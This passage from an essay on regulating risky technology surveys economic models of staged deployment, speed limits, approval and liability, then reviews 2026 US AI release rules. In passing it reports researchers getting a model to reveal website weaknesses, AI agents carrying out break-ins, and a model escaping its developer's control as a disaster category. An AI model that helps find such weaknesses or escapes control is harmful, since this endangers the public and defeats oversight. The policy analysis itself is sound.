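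This result depends on judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the company's estimate of 40% is right, the limit of 5,063 people gives up a quarter of what the best test would achieve, and a tax on actual harm would have led the company to choose that test. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that such a tax works well when courts can measure the harm and companies know much more than regulators. A limit also can't make a company test on more people when the company is more pessimistic than the regulator.

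In an earlier draft, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) applied the same model to red-teaming, in which a company hires experts to attack its own product. This application is less convincing because experts in a laboratory may expose nobody else to harm, in which case the regulator has no reason to limit their number. The 2026 version covers only tests on users and cites Project Glasswing as an example, although the partners' main job there was to repair flaws.

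The model also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the product and that the harm then stops. For an irreversible release, Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so the regulator can only allow or forbid it. A limited first stage then has no value, whereas in Gans's model a warning could still protect the streets that didn't yet have the buses.

### A speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a technology that a company can scale up or hold steady but never scale back. Evidence comes from both use and the passage of time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either cares less about harm than society does or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know how much more the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from society's.

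One proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the scale of deployment, and it raises the cap if the public evidence is good enough. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the public evidence.

Suppose a hundred towns want driverless buses, which they can never remove once introduced, and 40 of the towns would get dangerous ones. On quiet streets, safe buses give a town a benefit of 1 per period and dangerous ones do harm of 1. Across the whole town, the benefit is 2 and the harm is 6. Between periods, news from elsewhere reveals half of the dangers that are still unknown. Starting on quiet streets also reveals half of the unknown dangers immediately, through near misses. If all three periods count equally, the best limits are as follows.

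| Period | Limit for towns with no sign of danger | What happens | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No buses | Before the next period, 20 towns learn that their buses would be dangerous | 0 |
| 2 | Quiet streets | 80 towns start, and 10 of them see near misses | 40 |
| 3 | Whole town | 5 more towns learn of danger and stay on quiet streets, while 65 expand | 75 |

The three-period total is 115. Allowing the buses on quiet streets in the first period would reduce it to 95, because more towns would be stuck with dangerous buses. An ordinary cost-benefit test would still allow them then, because the hundred towns would together gain 20 from them.

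The next table shows what society gains if companies choose the pace, with and without the limit.

| What the companies know and care about | Gain without a limit | Gain with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| They know only the public evidence and count half the harm | 80 | 115 |
| They know only the public evidence and count a tenth of the harm | −60 | 115 |
| They know for certain whether their buses are safe and count half the harm | 360 | 180 |

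Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem states that no other rule based on public evidence guarantees society more in the worst case. In that case, the company knows nothing beyond the public evidence, and the regulator can do no better than choose the pace itself. A company that knows more may go slower than the limit, but only because it has bad news or expects to learn something important. Society has at least as much reason to be careful as the company does, so a company that stays below the limit never makes society worse off than if the regulator had set the pace.

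Their second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales. For these, of all the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace during deployment. Under the rising quorum in the section on voting, by contrast, unsure voters would want to change the schedule once the trial was running.

The last row of the table shows that society can lose half of what it could have had in exchange for the guarantee, because companies that know their buses are safe must wait anyway. A regulator shouldn't use this limit if it has good reason to think that companies know whether their buses are safe and care enough to act on that knowledge.

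The regulator must also be able to work out the best path, measure the scale of deployment and stop any company that exceeds the limit. The calculation is short in the bus example, but for a new technology nobody knows the probabilities it requires. The theorem also assumes that companies are never more cautious than society. A company that leaves the testing to its rivals, as in the earlier models of free-riding, may deploy too slowly, and a speed limit won't speed it up.

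Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time can help people reduce harm, for example through safety research or new laws, as well as learn about it. The same kind of limit is still best if harm becomes harder to reduce as the technology grows. In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The break-ins by AI agents described in the last section became known the following month.

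### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A limit on the speed of deployment requires a regulator to follow a technology closely for years. Most industries have simpler rules. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares liability for harm, orders to withdraw a product, and a system in which a regulator approves the launch and can later order withdrawal.

In one model, a company first pays for research, which gradually raises or lowers everyone's belief that the product is good. Use after the launch provides more evidence. The best policy for society has three cut-offs. During research, the company should abandon the product if the belief falls low enough and launch it if the belief rises high enough. After the launch, it should withdraw the product if the belief falls to a third level between those two. Without regulation, the company earns the same from a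 bad product as from a good one, so it launches at once and never withdraws.

If the company received all the benefits of a good product, the regulator would only need to make it pay for all the damage from a bad one. Suppose instead that a good product is worth 2 a year to society but earns the company only 1. A bad product also earns the company 1 but costs everyone else 5, so society loses 4. With full liability, the company also loses 4 a year from a bad product, but it gains only half of what society gains from a good one. It therefore does too little research and withdraws the product too easily.

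A charge of 3 a year leaves the company with a gain of 1 or a loss of 2, half of society's gain or loss in each case, so the company withdraws at the right belief. But it pays the full cost of research with only half as much at stake, so it abandons some products too soon and launches others on too little evidence. No single charge can correct the decisions to withdraw, abandon and launch all at once.

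If a regulator instead orders withdrawal at the same belief, the company keeps its earnings until the order comes and is willing to do more research. It also launches sooner if research is cheap. (The introduction to the 2021 revision states the opposite, but the formal result supports an earlier launch.)

Approval lets the regulator control the launch too, but the company still decides when to abandon its research. If the company gets most of the benefits, it continues research for too long, because it would profit even from a bad product that got approved. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then set the standards that are best for society and add some liability to discourage excessive research. If other people get most of the benefits, the company gives up too soon. The regulator should then drop liability and make both approval and continued sale easier than would otherwise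 be best.

They argue that actual rules roughly follow this pattern, with more reliance on approval where a good product brings larger benefits to others.

| Industry | Approval before sale | Checks and withdrawal afterwards | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consumer products | Little | Little | Important |
| Aircraft | Lenient | Some | Important |
| Medicines | Clinical trials | Some | Rare |

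The fit between Henry and colleagues' theory and the rules doesn't show that the rules are good. American regulators let aircraft makers certify many parts themselves, and a 2015 government audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight, and two of the aircraft later crashed. The theory can justify lenient approval, but manufacturers' influence over their regulator could explain it just as well.

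The theory also applies poorly to staged deployment because, in the model, research costs money but hurts nobody. When the research happens on a public street, a regulator who encourages more of it also exposes more bystanders to risk.

### Promising not to reopen a decision

A regulator who wants to encourage a company could go further and promise never to order a withdrawal. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) examines when this makes sense. In its model, people learn a product's effects only after a company starts using it, and reversing that decision has a cost.

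They first conclude that a regulator should block a product at the start only if it is harmful on average and too expensive to undo. Suppose the chance of danger is 30% and, as usual, safe buses across the whole district are worth 1 per period and dangerous ones lose 3. The council should allow the buses if removing them would cost less than about 1.4, and block them if it would cost more.

A promise not to reopen the decision can help when a product is good on average but not very profitable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the buses are dangerous, the company earns 0.2 per period either way, and removing them would cost it 2. If the council will order removal when the buses prove dangerous, the company expects to lose 0.056, so it never starts.

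| The council's policy | What the company expects | What society expects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous buses at the company's expense | −0.056, so it does not start | 0 |
| Never reopen the decision | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Remove dangerous buses and pay the company 0.28 if it has to remove them | 0, just enough to start | 0.52 |

Compensation is the best policy because the council keeps the power to stop the buses. Ottaviani and Wickelgren recommend the promise only if compensation is impossible and the company would gain less than society from a product that stays in use. Even then, dangerous buses keep running one time in five. If the buses mainly hurt outsiders, the council would be giving up the outsiders' main protection to encourage the company.

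The council could also promise to reverse only the worst cases. But a company would find that promise hard to check, because it can see whether a regulator has reversed a decision but not what standard the regulator applied.

Companies may also make their products harder to remove. Suppose the company in this example could choose between buses that cost 1 to remove and a system that costs 3 to remove. The council would never remove the system, because that would prevent only 2.7 of later losses. The system is therefore worth an expected 0.38 to both the company and society, while the buses are worth 0.14 to the company and 0.72 to society. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a company always makes reversal costlier than is best for society when the regulator can't commit in advance. They suggest that Facebook may have done this by integrating its platform with WhatsApp, a messaging service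 that it bought in 2014 with regulators' approval. A council could prevent this by approving the buses only if there is a cheap, tested way to remove them.

### When the regulator acts only after launch

Some regulators learn about new products too late to act before launch. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask who should look for harm in that case. In their model, a company divides its resources between making the product succeed and investigating its dangers, so putting more into safety makes success less likely. They mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, didn't deliver it, and later disbanded the team.

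After the launch, the regulator can investigate within a fixed budget. If it finds proof of harm, it can fine the company or ban the product. Without proof it can't impose a fine, but it may be able to order a precautionary ban. It cares more about consumers than about profits, so it tends to be too cautious. Figueroa and colleagues show that the right combination of fines, budget and power to ban can correct this. Limiting the budget matters most when the expected harm is small. When the harm is very large, the regulator needs ample resources, the highest possible fines and the power to ban without proof.

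But under those rules the company has no reason to look for harm itself. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose dangers are unknown, so revealing them would only expose the company to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the company can show how harmful it is. Suppose a product in this second group would earn 10 if allowed. If the fine for the harm the company reveals is also 10, the company gets nothing whether it investigates or not. A fine of 6 would leave it with 4 and give it a reason to investigate. To get companies to look for harm, lawmakers may therefore have to keep fines below their most efficient level, or allow precautionary bans where they would otherwise be excessive.

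This conclusion assumes that the company can't keep its findings secret and can't easily change the product afterwards. The second assumption fits asbestos or lead paint better than software. A company that can fix the problems it finds has a reason to look for them even when fines are high, because fixing them lets it avoid the fines.

### Release rules for AI in 2026

In May 2026, Guerreiro and colleagues wrote that the United States relied mainly on liability after harm occurs. They thought the European Union was closer to their two-stage approval, because its AI Act bans some uses and provides for supervised trials before full deployment. Within weeks, the American government was also influencing releases.

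President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It tells agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The threshold is a classified test of hacking ability, and developers may ask whether their model meets it, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a compulsory system would need such a test.

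The government completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to export restrictions. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to reveal weaknesses in websites, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The restrictions covered all foreign nationals, possibly including those on Anthropic's own staff, so the company blocked access for everyone. The models were unavailable for 19 days.

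Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called this intervention arbitrary. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found that the export rules fit the case poorly. In 2025 the Commerce Department had cancelled the rule that would have put model weights on its control list.

Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it was acting under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This stage lasted two weeks, as De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and the government published no criteria for choosing the organisations. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary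 "in name only".

Two proposals would put clearer rules into law. Two members of Congress introduced one of them, the American AI Security Act, on November 10. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before a first release or after a major change. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

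Anthropic has drafted a different bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that there was a foreseeable danger of disaster in the near future. The disaster would have to do over $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

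| Rule | Threshold for acting | Pace of deployment | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | A classified test of hacking ability | Up to 30 days of government access | No compulsory licensing |
| Export restrictions on Anthropic | None published | None | Used for 19 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None published | Two weeks with vetted users | Not tested |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Commerce Department to define the models covered | A review of 30 to 60 days | Review can hold up a release or a major update |
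| Anthropic's draft bill | $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | None | Yes, through a federal judge |

None of these rules is a speed limit of the kind Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. A 30-day review delays a release, but the developer can then go from no users to hundreds of millions as fast as it likes. The delay's length also doesn't depend on how much anyone has learned. Under the proposed act, a regulator that had found no danger because it had barely started looking would have the same effect as one that had looked carefully.

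The export restrictions gave the government the power to stop a deployment, though it wouldn't work on a model whose weights were already published. Without a published threshold, a developer can't tell what would make the government use that power again. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the risk of a costly reversal can deter a company from launching even a product that is good on average. De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold while keeping the tests secret, as American export rules have long done for encryption.

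Companies also set rules for themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety framework, and Koh and Sanguanmoo cite all three as examples of the view that going slowly gives time to reduce harm. A framework can set a threshold or a pace, but the company decides whether it has met the threshold and can rewrite the framework. These frameworks therefore don't solve the problem Guerreiro and colleagues started with, which is that an optimistic company will honestly judge its product safe too soon.

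In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Their pledge comes closest to a commitment to withdraw systems, but it is not yet clear how it will be enforced. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

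A regulator would need experts to gather and judge evidence if it wanted to base the pace of deployment on it. The US government's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular systems.
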